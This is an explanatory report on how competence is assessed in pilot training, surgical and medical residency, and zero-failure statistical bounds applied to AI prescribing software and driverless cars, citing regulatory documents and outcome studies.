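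Auditors often cannot review a grade later because the instructor recorded no reasons for it. Halldale's *Why Competency-Based Training Can't Scale Without Intelligence*, an article in the aviation training press, reports that at one airline about 95% of "meets standard" grades had no comment and no record of the behaviours behind them. This is partly by design, since Ramsdale and colleagues advise instructors to record behaviours for high and low grades but not for a 3. This saves instructors time but leaves auditors with very little evidence about a large share of the pilots who passed.

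### The American programme and the European rules

The United States had a related system, the Advanced Qualification Program, long before ICAO's manual. It is about three decades old and lets airlines design their own training if they analyse the job in detail and send the FAA data on the results. Douglas Farrow, who managed the program at the FAA, and KD VanDrie, who managed it at US Airways, compare the two methods in Halldale's *Clearing the Confusion About AQP, CBTA, & EBT*. They favour the American one, which they say covers about 90% of US airline pilots.

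The American program breaks each flying task into the knowledge, skills and attitudes it requires, which produces hundreds of narrow competencies compared with ICAO's eight broad ones. It also has a wider scope, covering pilots' first training at an airline, their promotion to captain, and the training of flight attendants and dispatchers. Airlines send the FAA more than 50 anonymised grades per pilot in each recurrent training cycle. The program does not replace the 1,500-hour requirement for new first officers.

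American airlines also put the main test, a full simulated flight, at the end of recurrent training, whereas ICAO puts it at the start to find out what each pilot needs. Farrow and VanDrie find it extremely unusual for a course to test at the beginning but not at the end. Instructors in evidence-based training grade the final scenario phase, but they may interrupt and coach the pilot during it, so that grade is weaker evidence of what the pilot can do alone. The methods are converging, since several American airlines now use ICAO's eight competencies to record the reasons for high and low grades.

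European regulators introduced evidence-based training in stages. From 2016, airlines could adopt a mixed version that kept the conventional pass-or-fail check. EASA's *Explanatory Note to Decision 2021/002/R* (2021) accompanies a December 2020 regulation that allowed a full version, in which the modules replace that check. Before adopting the full version, an airline must have spent two years running a programme to measure agreement among instructors. Its pilots must then complete at least two modules to renew their permission to fly a particular type of aircraft. Competency grades in Europe therefore already help to decide whether pilots keep a legal authorization, though pilots first obtain it in other ways.

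### The objection at ICAO's 2025 Assembly

The argument over competencies intensified when their use seemed likely to spread beyond recurrent training. In 2020 ICAO extended the principles to all pilot licensing, according to *Competency-Based Training and Assessment (CBTA) Expansion within the Aviation System*, a paper by IATA. IATA, the airlines' international trade association, had organised the group that developed evidence-based training.

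In 2025, the United States and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) submitted a paper to ICAO's Assembly. They accepted that competency-based assessment had value, but objected that industry groups had chosen the competencies by consensus and nobody had validated them. They argued that ICAO "confuses what is desired with what is observable". Wanting pilots to have good situation awareness doesn't show that it is a single ability, or that an instructor can measure it by watching for nine behaviours. The same question of validity arises for tests of AI systems.

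The paper's other complaints were practical. An informal IFALPA survey had found that grading differed both within and between airlines. In a 2023 ICAO survey, 52% of the 67 member states that replied had not implemented competency-based training, and only 10% had implemented more than half of the framework. The United States and IFALPA asked ICAO to keep the current hours minimums and to run competency-based training alongside conventional training until data showed that it worked. They also wanted organisations with a possible conflict of interest to withdraw from the relevant panels, because some of the method's supporters expected it to reduce training hours. IFALPA's members are working pilots, so they also have a financial interest in keeping the minimums.

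IATA had already argued that conventional training concentrates on a few technical skills and therefore produces little information about how pilots communicate, make decisions or work together. Competency grades give airlines data on all of these, which they can combine with accident and incident reports. IATA also maintains that experience has shown that the method works better than training based on tasks or hours, and it lists regulators that have adopted the method, including those of Australia and the United Arab Emirates. Adoption shows that regulators have confidence in the method, but that is much weaker evidence that it works better than a comparison of results would be.

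Supporters can also cite the data behind ICAO's manual, which cover millions of flights and thousands of accidents. These data are good evidence that the training topics aren't arbitrary, but weaker evidence for the competencies, because the working group started with the list of competencies and then looked at how past accidents were distributed across it. Analysts can sort almost any accident under a heading as broad as "situation awareness", but that doesn't show that a pilot who scores well on it is less likely to crash.

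The American position was less of a reversal than it may appear. In a 2019 ICAO paper, *Multi-Pronged Approach to Enhancing Pilot Training and Competency*, the United States, Canada and Singapore had urged countries to adopt competency-based or evidence-based methods, arguing that hours alone do not always capture a pilot's competence. A country can consistently believe that hours are a poor measure and that their proposed replacement is still unproven.

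### Evidence that pilots fly more safely

The most impressive outcome figure comes from the American program. When Farrow and VanDrie wrote, no airline using it had had a death attributed to pilot error for more than 15 years. But the pilots' union credits the 1,500-hour rule for much the same safety record, and other reforms took effect in the same years. Nearly all American airline pilots are in the program, so there are few outside it to compare them with.

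There is even less evidence for ICAO's method. The United States and IFALPA found no trials comparing it with conventional training, and no data showing that it is at least as good. In its own manual, ICAO had told airlines to expect regulators to require "irrefutable proof" that a change in training was an improvement, including a carefully designed trial.

A trial of evidence-based training looks feasible. Airlines already use flight recorders to track unstable approaches and hard landings, which, unlike crashes, happen often enough to compare. An airline that moved one fleet to evidence-based training a year or two before another could compare how the rates of these events changed in each fleet. To assess decision-making and teamwork, which recorders don't capture, it would need observers in the cockpit.

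Some older evidence casts doubt on ICAO's assumption that competencies carry over from one situation to another. In the early 1990s, an American industry committee was designing the simulated flights used as tests in the Advanced Qualification Program. According to Farrow and VanDrie, the committee was surprised to find that crews who managed their workload well in one scenario managed it badly in another. Farrow and VanDrie suspect that technical skills such as manual flying transfer better than skills such as teamwork, which seem to depend more on the circumstances. If so, a good performance in one scenario is weak evidence of general ability, and an assessor needs to see the same pilot handle several kinds of problems.

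## How medical residents are judged ready to work unsupervised

Senior doctors in a teaching hospital can watch a trainee treat real patients for years, whereas an airline instructor grades a pilot after only a few hours in a simulator. After medical school, most American doctors spend at least three years as residents, treating patients under supervision while they learn a specialty. General surgeons spend at least five. A state can license a resident after the first year, but she normally stays under supervision until her programme decides she can work alone.

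### Five years and 850 operations

Residents qualify mostly by spending the required time in training, but surgical residents must also complete a minimum number of operations. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits American programmes, lists the minimums in *Defined Category Minimum Numbers for General Surgery Residents and Credit Role* (2019). The table compares some of these minimums with the average numbers completed by one hospital's graduates, taken from Trinity Health Michigan's *2024-2025 Graduating Resident Class ACGME Defined Category Case Numbers* (2025).

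| Operations | Minimum | Average for the 2025 graduates |
|---|---|---|
| All major operations | 850 | 1,117 |
| Gallbladder and bile ducts | 85 | 152 |
| Hernia | 85 | 125 |
| Large intestine | 40 | 102 |
| Liver | 5 | 6 |
| Pancreas | 5 | 5 |

These graduates did nearly a third more operations than they needed, but almost no extra ones on the liver or pancreas. A surgeon with a high total can still have gaps in her experience, as can a pilot with many logged hours.

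The rules for counting an operation are stricter than those for counting a flight hour. A resident gets credit as the surgeon only if she had a significant role in diagnosing the patient, choosing and performing the operation, and providing care before and after it. Assisting another surgeon does not count towards the 850. But under ACGME's rules, credit does not depend on how well the operation went or how often the supervisor had to step in. If a senior resident teaches a junior one through an operation, it can count towards both residents' totals.

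Residents can meet the minimums without being ready to operate alone. *SIMPL data, complex procedures* analysed supervisors' ratings of American surgical residents in their final year. For operations on the upper digestive tract and for weight-loss surgery, fewer than half of the ratings showed both competence and meaningful autonomy. These are advanced operations, and surgeons who specialise in them often train for longer. About a third of the variation in autonomy was between programmes, so the ratings also reflect local habits, and some residents may have been capable of more than their supervisors let them do.

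### What the duty-hour trials tested

In 2003 the ACGME limited residents to 80 hours of work a week and capped the length of their shifts. Some surgeons objected that the caps made residents hand over their patients at dangerous moments. Two large randomised trials tested alternative schedules, but both kept the 80-hour week, so they did not test whether residents need more or less training in total.

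The first trial, FIRST, covered 138,691 patients and assigned 117 general surgery programmes to either the standard rules or flexible ones, which removed the limits on shift length and the minimum time off between shifts. According to *National Cluster-Randomized Trial of Duty-Hour Flexibility in Surgical Training* (2016), 9.1% of patients in the flexible group died or had serious complications within 30 days, compared with 9.0% in the standard group. Among residents with flexible schedules, 7.0% reported leaving during an operation, compared with 13.2% of those on standard schedules. Karl Bilimoria, who led the trial, argued in Northwestern University's *Longer Shifts for Surgical Residents are Safe for Patients* (2016) that patients want the doctor who knows them to stay through the critical parts of their care.

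The second trial, iCOMPARE, applied a similar design to 63 internal medicine programmes, and *Sleep and alertness in a duty hour flexibility trial in internal medicine* (2019) confirms that its flexible group also kept the 80-hour week. The rate of deaths within 30 days fell by 0.1 percentage points in the flexible programmes and by 0.5 points in the standard ones. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a disadvantage of up to one point for flexible schedules, which passed because the upper limit of the estimate was 0.93. The result does not rule out a small increase in deaths under flexible schedules.

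Both trials measured what happened to patients while the residents were still training. *Association of residency work hour reform with long term quality and costs* (Jena, Farid and colleagues, 2019) came closer to testing whether shorter hours produce worse doctors. It examined 485,685 hospital admissions of Medicare patients and compared new internists (specialists in internal medicine) who had trained entirely under the 2003 limits with those who had trained at least partly before them. To allow for general improvements in hospital care, it subtracted the change in outcomes over the same years among patients of internists in their tenth year of practice. The estimated effect on 30-day mortality was a fall of 0.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.8 to a rise of 0.6.

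The limits on working hours did no detectable harm to the internists who trained under them. Jena and colleagues knew when each doctor had trained but not how many hours each had worked, and some programmes may have changed little in practice. Surgeons, who need hands-on practice, may also lose more from shorter hours than internists do. Still, the result suggests that the last hours of a very long week taught internists little that affected whether their patients survived.

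### Skill and volume

Researchers can study surgeons' skill separately from their experience by having other surgeons watch recordings of their operations. Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues (2013), in *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery*, asked 20 weight-loss surgeons in Michigan for one video each of a gastric bypass, an operation that reroutes food past most of the stomach. At least ten other surgeons rated each video for technical skill on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing who was operating. The surgeons' average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8. The researchers compared these ratings with a registry of 10,343 patients.

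Surgeons whose videos were rated in the lowest quarter had complications in 14.5% of cases, compared with 5.2% for those in the highest quarter. The surgeons chose their own videos, presumably good ones, so it is remarkable that ratings of a single recording separated them so well. But each quarter contained only five surgeons, and the groups could have differed in other ways, such as the quality of their hospitals or teams.

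*Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* (Varban, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016) found that the five top-rated surgeons in a group of 20 did an average of 240 weight-loss operations a year, compared with 105 for the bottom five. Practice may have made the top five skilful, or their skill may have attracted patients. A regulator that counted only cases would probably have picked many of the same surgeons, but it could not have identified a busy surgeon with poor technique.

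Varban and colleagues also found that surgeons' ratings for gastric bypass did not predict complications after a related operation, sleeve gastrectomy, which removes part of the stomach. The complication rate was 5.7% for the top-rated surgeons and 5.5% for the bottom-rated. *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy* reports that skill rated on videos of sleeve gastrectomy itself also had no significant effect on the overall complication rate, though top-rated surgeons had less bleeding and fewer repeat operations. The first result therefore doesn't establish that surgical skill fails to carry over from one operation to another. Poor technique may simply do less harm in sleeve gastrectomy, in which case an assessor learns most by watching candidates do work where poor technique has serious consequences.

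A trainee's own complication rate is hard to interpret, because a supervisor is there to prevent complications. *Association of resident training with complication risk* combined nine studies of hip and knee replacements, covering 51,442 operations. Those involving residents had a 7% higher risk of complications, a difference that could be due to chance. This is reassuring for patients, but because the residents worked with supervisors, it cannot show how they would have done alone.

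### Milestones and entrustable activities

Since 2013, the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) has required programmes to rate every resident on Milestones, which describe stages of progress in six areas: patient care, medical knowledge, professionalism, communication, learning from one's own practice, and working within the health system. Each area is divided into narrower abilities. *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings* (Smith, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2024) reports that vascular surgery has 31 of them. Programmes report the ratings twice a year. Level 4 on the five-point scale means "ready for unsupervised practice". It is a recommended goal, but residents can graduate without reaching it.

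Milestones, like the competencies that ICAO lists for pilots, describe a person. A supervisor has to make more specific decisions, such as whether a resident may operate tonight while the supervisor is elsewhere in the building. Olle ten Cate, an education researcher in Utrecht, proposed organising assessment around such decisions. He defined an entrustable professional activity (EPA) as work that a supervisor can hand over to a trainee who is ready for it, from a single operation to running a clinic. *Curated Collections for Clinician Educators* recommends mapping EPAs to competencies in a grid, because each activity requires several competencies and most competencies contribute to several activities.

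In Canada, the Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons built its national training system, Competence by Design, on these ideas. *Implementation of structured feedback in a psychiatry residency program in Canada* describes how the system divides residency into stages and has supervisors assess residents frequently, mainly to help them improve. A committee then reviews the accumulated assessments and decides whether each resident is ready for the next stage. The reform went well beyond assessment. *Competence By Design* describes 14 linked changes, and the system's designers also reconsidered how programmes earn accreditation and what role time should play in training.

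### One decision about a gallbladder

Entrustment scales differ in wording, but a common version has five levels. The last column of the table applies these levels to removing a gallbladder through small incisions, one of the most common operations in general surgery.

| Level | What the resident may do | Removing a gallbladder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observe | Watches the supervisor operate |
| 2 | Act with the supervisor present | Operates while the supervisor watches or assists |
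| 3 | Act with the supervisor on call nearby | Operates while the supervisor is in the building |
| 4 | Act unsupervised | Operates on her own responsibility |
| 5 | Supervise others | Takes a junior resident through the operation |

To remove a gallbladder, the surgeon has to cut the small duct that connects it to the main bile duct. The worst common mistake is to cut the main duct instead, which can cause lasting harm. To avoid this, she clears away the surrounding tissue until she can see exactly two structures entering the gallbladder, the small duct and an artery, before cutting either one. Inflammation makes this much harder.

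Suppose a fourth-year resident has removed 60 gallbladders, and one supervisor has watched the last 20. In the 15 cases where the gallbladder was not inflamed, she got a clear view every time, and he gave no advice during the last ten. The other five were inflamed. He talked her through three of them and took over in the fourth. In the fifth, she stopped, told him she could not tell which duct was which, and asked for help.

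After each operation, the supervising surgeon records how much help the resident needed. One scale for this, quoted in *A collective case study of supervision and competence judgments*, runs from "I had to perform the procedure" to "I didn't need to be there". These ratings describe past operations, but entrustment is a decision about future patients. For planned operations on gallbladders that are not inflamed, he moves her to level 3, provided she calls him if she cannot get a clear view. She stays at level 2 for inflamed gallbladders.

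Ten operations without an injury cannot show that the resident would rarely cut the wrong duct, because even a mediocre surgeon seldom does. The supervisor's evidence is that she took the precautions that prevent the injury and stopped when she could not complete them. The case minimum is weaker evidence because it does not distinguish inflamed gallbladders from easy ones. She is 25 short of the 85 gallbladder and bile duct operations she needs to graduate, but a resident could reach 85 with easy operations alone.

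This authorization is narrow, and the supervisor can still tighten it for a particular patient. If the next planned operation is on someone with severe liver disease, the supervisor may decide to stay in the room. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* gives the example of a supervisor who might let a student question, without supervision, a 29-year-old with a cough, but would have to reconsider if the patient were 49 and also had chest pain.

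Supervisors' decisions are less orderly than the table suggests. Everyday entrustment is often implicit, and the needs of a busy ward can influence it. *Ward rounds in internal medicine* reports no gold standard for when to entrust a task and finds that the levels are hard to tell apart. Some supervision also happens before the resident sees the patient. In *Bridging the gap*, a supervisor says he sends first-year doctors in alone after trying to "plant a seed in their head" about what to look for. Finding the problem after such a hint is weaker evidence of competence than finding it without one.

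### Whether ratings predict what happens to patients

*Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) compared Milestone ratings with scores on the exam internists take for certification after residency. The study followed 6,898 new hospitalists, doctors who treat patients only in hospital, through 455,120 hospital stays by Medicare patients. It adjusted for differences between patients and compared doctors within the same hospital.

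Only the exam scores predicted how patients did. Within seven days, patients whose doctor had scored in the top quarter were 8.0% less likely to die and 9.3% less likely to return to hospital than patients whose doctor had scored in the bottom quarter. Since 3.5% of all patients died within seven days, the difference in mortality amounts to about three deaths per thousand stays. Doctors with high overall Milestone ratings had a mortality rate 2.7% higher than doctors with low ratings, which is well within the range of chance. Even the Milestone rating for medical knowledge, which is what the exam measures, did not predict patient outcomes.

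The lead author works for the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which owns the exam. In ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024), he says the findings support the view that a good standardised exam gives more meaningful feedback than even well-constructed subjective judgements by evaluators. A study of one set of ratings can't support so broad a conclusion. His co-author Bruce Landon was more cautious, and is quoted in Medical Xpress (2024) as saying that different tests work for different purposes. The researchers think Milestones may still help the people who run training programmes.

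There is similar evidence for the United States Medical Licensing Examination, which doctors must pass for a licence. USMLE's *New Study* (2023) reports that, in an analysis of nearly 200,000 hospital stays in Pennsylvania, patients of doctors with higher scores were less likely to die. The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024), a critique of that analysis, points out that the researchers were affiliated with an organisation behind the exam and that candidates' fees paid for the research. It also calls the effect small, at about 0.2 percentage points of mortality across two-thirds of doctors. Its most serious objection is that many people treat each hospital patient, so a death is weak evidence of how well any one of them performed. High scorers may also do better because their scores got them into better residencies.

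The last two objections also apply to the study by Gray and colleagues, though comparing doctors within the same hospital removes some of the differences between workplaces. But if teamwork made it impossible to trace outcomes to individual doctors, the certification exam should not have predicted those outcomes either. It did, which suggests that the problem was with the Milestone ratings themselves.

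Surgical Milestones have done only slightly better. *Association of Surgical Resident Competency Ratings With Patient Outcomes* (Kendrick, Thelen and colleagues, 2023) linked the ratings of 701 general surgery residents to 12,400 operations from their first two years of practice. Complications followed 23% of operations by surgeons rated proficient and 22% of those by surgeons rated not yet proficient. *Association of ACGME Milestones With Other Performance Measures in General Surgery* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) combined 16 studies and found a correlation of 0.59 between Milestones and EPA ratings, but no significant correlation between Milestones and patient outcomes. Supervisors who use the two systems largely agree about which residents are doing well, but their agreement does not prove that either system is accurate.

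Smith and colleagues studied 327 recent vascular surgery graduates who had together done 4,213 repairs of a bulging aorta, the body's main artery. In programmes with an average rating of 3.5, a surgeon rated one point above her peers had half the odds of causing a major complication. One point is about three times the typical spread within a programme, so the usual gap between two colleagues would go with a much smaller difference in odds. In programmes that gave higher average ratings, the link between ratings and complications was not statistically significant. Smith and colleagues suggest that the stricter programmes may have guarded against inflated grades and used more of the scale.

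Other results support that explanation. Ferguson, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Program Differences in ACGME General Surgery Milestone 2.0 Ratings*, examined two areas of the Milestones for 7,581 residents. Differences between programmes accounted for one-third to two-thirds of the variation in ratings. Up to 36% of programmes gave all their residents in a given year the same rating, which usually matched the year of training. In those programmes, the ratings largely measured time served rather than competency.

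The timing of ratings also matters. Wirtalla, Finn and colleagues, in *The Predictive Performance of General Surgery Milestones on Post-Graduation Outcomes* (2024), found that the final ratings of 278 surgeons barely distinguished between them. The ratings that best predicted deaths and serious complications came from 12 to 18 months before graduation, when teachers could still give a low mark without putting a resident's career at risk. This finding needs to be replicated, because the researchers' model searched 120 features of the ratings, and a search that wide can turn up patterns by chance.

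None of these studies tested entrustment decisions against patient outcomes. Supervisors may take more care when deciding whether to leave a resident alone with one of their patients than when filling in a form twice a year, because they will have to deal with the consequences. It is therefore plausible that entrustment decisions are better judgements, but this still needs evidence.

### Letting the pace vary

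If competency is the standard, some residents should finish early and others late. The best-known attempt to put this into practice began in 2009 at the University of Toronto, where some orthopaedic surgery residents trained in modules. They completed the modules by showing the required skills instead of serving a fixed number of months. In the United States, Kinnear, Santen and colleagues studied how TIMELESS, a more recent pilot, affected residents' motivation. Motivation matters to a programme, but a regulator would want to know how the residents' later patients fared.

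A resident who finishes a year early has satisfied her programme's own assessors, but assessors who were too lenient would also produce early graduates, so early graduation is not evidence that the method works. A fair test would compare early graduates' results in independent practice with those of similar residents who stayed for the full term. Pilots are usually too small for this, because serious complications are uncommon and it would take years for a few dozen graduates to have enough of them to compare.

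### Objections to the reforms

The most common complaint is about the workload. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that programme directors and trainees worry about the "enormous cost and burden" of Milestones, given the limited evidence that they improve training. Every form takes a supervisor's time, and a tired supervisor with several to fill in may give everyone the same mark.

Some organisations have responded by shortening the forms. In *GMC approval secured for new Formative Assessment framework*, Britain's Royal College of Psychiatrists announced changes that take effect over 18 months from February 2026. A form that colleagues use to give feedback on a trainee goes from 20 items to 7, and supervisors' end-of-placement forms gain an entrustment scale. In the United States, ACGME (2026) is making major revisions to the requirements shared by all specialties, and in February it suspended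 enforcement of several of them until the revisions are complete. Its general surgery requirements still describe "graded authority and responsibility" as a core principle of residency.

Teachers are also reluctant to fail trainees they know. In *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice*, Chen, Mylod and colleagues (2025) used ratings from six months before graduation, partly because ratings given at graduation tend to be lenient. They suggest that some directors mistake level 4 for a requirement, which would give those directors a reason to award it to everyone. Reformers reply that frequent assessment identifies problems while there is time to correct them, so fewer trainees fail.

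Ross, Binczyk and colleagues (2018), in *Association of a Competency-Based Assessment System With Identification*, offer some support for that reply. Among 458 Canadian residents, teachers more often documented that they had discussed a weakness with the resident after competency-based assessment began, which is encouraging. The share of residents with warnings on several rotations (placements in different departments) also fell, but this could mean that residents got help sooner or that assessors had become less willing to issue warnings.

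Another objection is that lists of competencies break professional judgement into fragments. A resident could be rated competent at taking a history, examining a patient and ordering tests, and still miss that the patient is dying. EPAs were partly a response to this problem, but designers can write them too narrowly as well. *Developing entrustable professional activities for family medicine training in South Africa* describes how designers replaced EPAs for single clinical skills with broader ones, such as managing a primary care clinic, and aimed for 30 to 40 in a four-year programme. Broader activities are closer to real work, but a decision to trust a resident with one is harder to interpret, because she may run a clinic well for months before seeing a patient with a condition she cannot handle.

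The hardest objection to answer is that hospitals draw up rotas months in advance and depend on residents to staff their wards. If one resident is ready to leave a rotation after six weeks and another needs fourteen, the hospital has to cover the first one's shifts and find extra supervision for the second. With entrustment, hospitals can compromise by keeping the calendar fixed and varying the supervision. The quicker resident stays for the full rotation but works more independently once she is ready. She cannot finish early, and the slower resident may still run out of time.

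### What a supervisor has seen

Exams have the better record at predicting patient outcomes, but they measure what a doctor knows when she is trying to show it. Asked what she should do after making a mistake, nearly every candidate will answer that she should tell her supervisor, but only someone who works with her can find out whether she does. If she phones at two in the morning to report that a patient's abdomen is soft and his fever has gone, her supervisor can check her report by examining the patient at seven. After dozens of such calls, the supervisor knows how far to rely on her reports.

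The supervisor also learns at what point the resident asks for help. At level 3 the supervisor is out of the room and will come only if the resident recognises trouble and calls, so the patient's safety depends on that call. A skilful resident who never calls may be more dangerous than a less skilful one who calls early. A written exam can hardly measure this, because candidates must answer every question alone and get no credit for saying that a case is beyond them.

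Some evidence suggests that supervisors can judge conduct. Chen and colleagues linked Milestone ratings for professionalism and communication to 87,885 surveys from patients of 1,349 new doctors. Doctors with higher communication ratings received the top overall score from 83.2% of patients, compared with 79.7% for those with lower ratings. The gap is small, and patients can judge courtesy more easily than whether a doctor has hidden a mistake from them, but the ratings did predict how doctors treated patients after supervision ended.

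The quality of these judgements depends on how well the supervisor has observed the resident. In *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students’ Clinical Skills Performance*, supervisors of medical students had to state whether they had watched the student care for patients, and whether they knew the student well enough to decide, before they could give an entrustment rating. They could also answer that they were unable to evaluate. A supervisor who has seen a resident twice has little basis for judging her honesty, and if he has to give a rating anyway, he may base it on her year of training.

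## How much failure-free operation shows

A supervisor who works beside a trainee sees how she handles each case, but a regulator deciding whether to authorize software may have only the number of cases it has handled and the number of failures. A record with no failures doesn't prove that the software is safe, because software that fails fairly often could also produce one by chance. This becomes less likely as the number of cases grows.

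In Utah's first AI prescribing program, Doctronic has doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class before the software handles that class alone, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). If the doctors find no serious error in those 250, how often could the software still be making one?

### The zero-failure bound

Let *p* be the chance that the software makes a serious error in any one case. The chance that it handles a case without one is 1 − *p*. If the cases are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in another, the chance that it handles *n* cases in a row without a serious error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

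Software with a 5% error rate would get through 250 cases cleanly about three times in a million attempts, so a clean run all but rules that rate out. With a 0.5% error rate it would succeed 29% of the time, so that rate remains quite possible. By convention, statisticians draw the line at the rate that would produce such a clean run only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

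When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the zero-failure bound, the highest failure rate still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a run that had no failures.

| Cases without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate | Failures per 100,000 cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 26,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.3 |

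After 250 clean renewals, the software could still be making a serious error in as many as about one case in 83. With 1,000 clean renewals, that upper bound falls to about one in 332. A more sophisticated analysis of the same number of cases would not lower the bound much further.

The 1.2% is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero. The 95% confidence means that if the true rate were 1.2% or higher, a run of 250 without a failure would happen at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 1.2%. That chance also depends on what people knew about the software beforehand, which Bayesian methods take into account.

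Surgeons faced the same problem when keyhole surgery was booming and some reported series of operations with no complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of the 3/*n* rule, recommending it for more than 30 cases. One of the injuries they had in mind was a cut bile duct. If a resident removes ten gallbladders without causing that injury, the count alone is still compatible with an injury rate as high as 26%, so a supervisor has to rely mainly on what he has seen of the resident's technique.

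### Runs with a few failures

The method also works when there have been some failures. If *n* cases each fail with probability *p*, the expected number of failures is *np*. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, gives the chance of at most one failure as e^(−*np*) × (1 + *np*). That equals 5% when *np* is 4.74, so after one failure the upper bound on *p* is 4.74/*n* instead of 3/*n*. *Duane plots*, from an engineering handbook by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists these factors, and the table below applies some of them to 1,000 cases.

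| Failures in 1,000 cases | Observed rate | Factor | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.00 | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 4.74 | 0.47% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 7.75 | 0.78% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 10.51 | 1.05% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 16.96 | 1.70% |

The imaginary AI system that made three serious errors in 1,500 hours could have a true rate as high as one in about 190 hours.

A regulator that allows no failures will also turn away many good systems. NIST warns that short tests are unfair to suppliers because marginally acceptable equipment has a large chance of failing them. Suppose the regulator wants to show that the error rate is below 1.2%. It could test 250 cases and allow no errors, or test 876 cases and allow up to five. Either test would pass software with a 1.2% error rate only 5% of the time. But software with a true rate of 0.5%, less than half the limit, would pass the shorter test only 29% of the time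 and the longer one about 72% of the time. The drawback of the longer test is that it takes three and a half times as many cases.

The regulator also has to decide what happens after a failure. If the developer can restart the count, the software will eventually handle 250 cases in a row without an error. Software that errs in 1.2% of cases would need about 1,600 cases on average to do so. Unless the software has changed, the record should include the earlier cases too.

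### Three calculations for driverless cars

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) is the best-known use of the zero-failure bound. The two RAND Corporation researchers asked how many miles driverless cars would have to cover to show they were safe if driving were the only evidence. They compared the cars with American drivers, whose rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They imagined a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, which would cover about 22 million miles a year.

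They first calculate how far the fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives 275 million miles, or 12.5 years of driving. The answer depends heavily on the confidence level. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, and at that level 64 million miles would be enough.

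The second calculation gives the distance the fleet would have to drive to measure its death rate to within 20%. With *x* deaths, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96/√*x* of the rate, so a margin of 20% requires 96 deaths. If the cars are about as safe as human drivers, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number, which would take 400 years.

In the third calculation, Kalra and Paddock assume that the cars really are 20% safer than human drivers and calculate how far they must drive to demonstrate it. Driving 5 billion miles would give a statistically significant result half of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take more than 500 years.

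| What the test must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The third answer is about 40 times the first because it allows for failures. Over 11.3 billion miles, the human rate would produce about 124 deaths, and a rate 20% lower would produce about 99. A count that averages 99 typically varies by about 10 in either direction by chance, so the difference of 25 deaths is about two and a half times the random variation, just enough to detect reliably. Over 275 million miles, the expected deaths are 3.0 and 2.4, and no statistical method could tell these apart with any confidence.

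The 275 million miles are therefore a minimum, and only an exceptionally safe fleet is likely to drive them without a death. A fleet 20% safer than human drivers would have about a 9% chance of doing so. Even a fleet with a tenth of the human death rate would have at least one death over that distance about a quarter of the time.

Small improvements are even harder to demonstrate, because the required mileage depends on the square of the difference between the two rates. For cars only 5% safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock calculate that 215 billion miles would be needed, a figure they call "almost ludicrous". Their 100-car fleet would take nearly 10,000 years to drive that far.

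A regulator could reduce the required mileage by accepting cars that were at most slightly worse than human drivers, an option Kalra and Paddock mention. The iCOMPARE trial of residents' hours had a similar limit, set in advance, on extra mortality. Suppose the limit were a death rate 20% above the human one, and the cars were actually 20% safer than human drivers. The difference to detect would be twice as large, so the fleet would need a quarter of the miles, about 2.8 billion, which would still take 130 years to drive.

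These calculations treat the human death rate as known and fixed, but it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles became safer. The rate also varies with road, weather and driver. The safety engineer Phil Koopman points out that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering comparison, such as comparing their cars' record in easy conditions with a human average that includes dangerous ones (Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). Kalra discloses that her spouse was an engineer on Google's driverless car project while she worked on the paper. A developer might well welcome the conclusion that nobody can prove a car's safety before its release, though readers can check the arithmetic.

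### Counting crashes instead of deaths

Most crashes kill nobody, so a regulator that counts all crashes, not just fatal ones, gets an answer much sooner. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, made this point on a mailing list for safety engineers shortly after RAND published its figures. Using RAND's graph, he estimated that driverless cars would need to drive 1 million miles to show that they crash no more often than human drivers. A hundred cars could do that in a year at 10,000 miles each. RAND's own figure is 1.6 million miles for reported crashes alone, and about 0.8 million when estimated unreported crashes are included.

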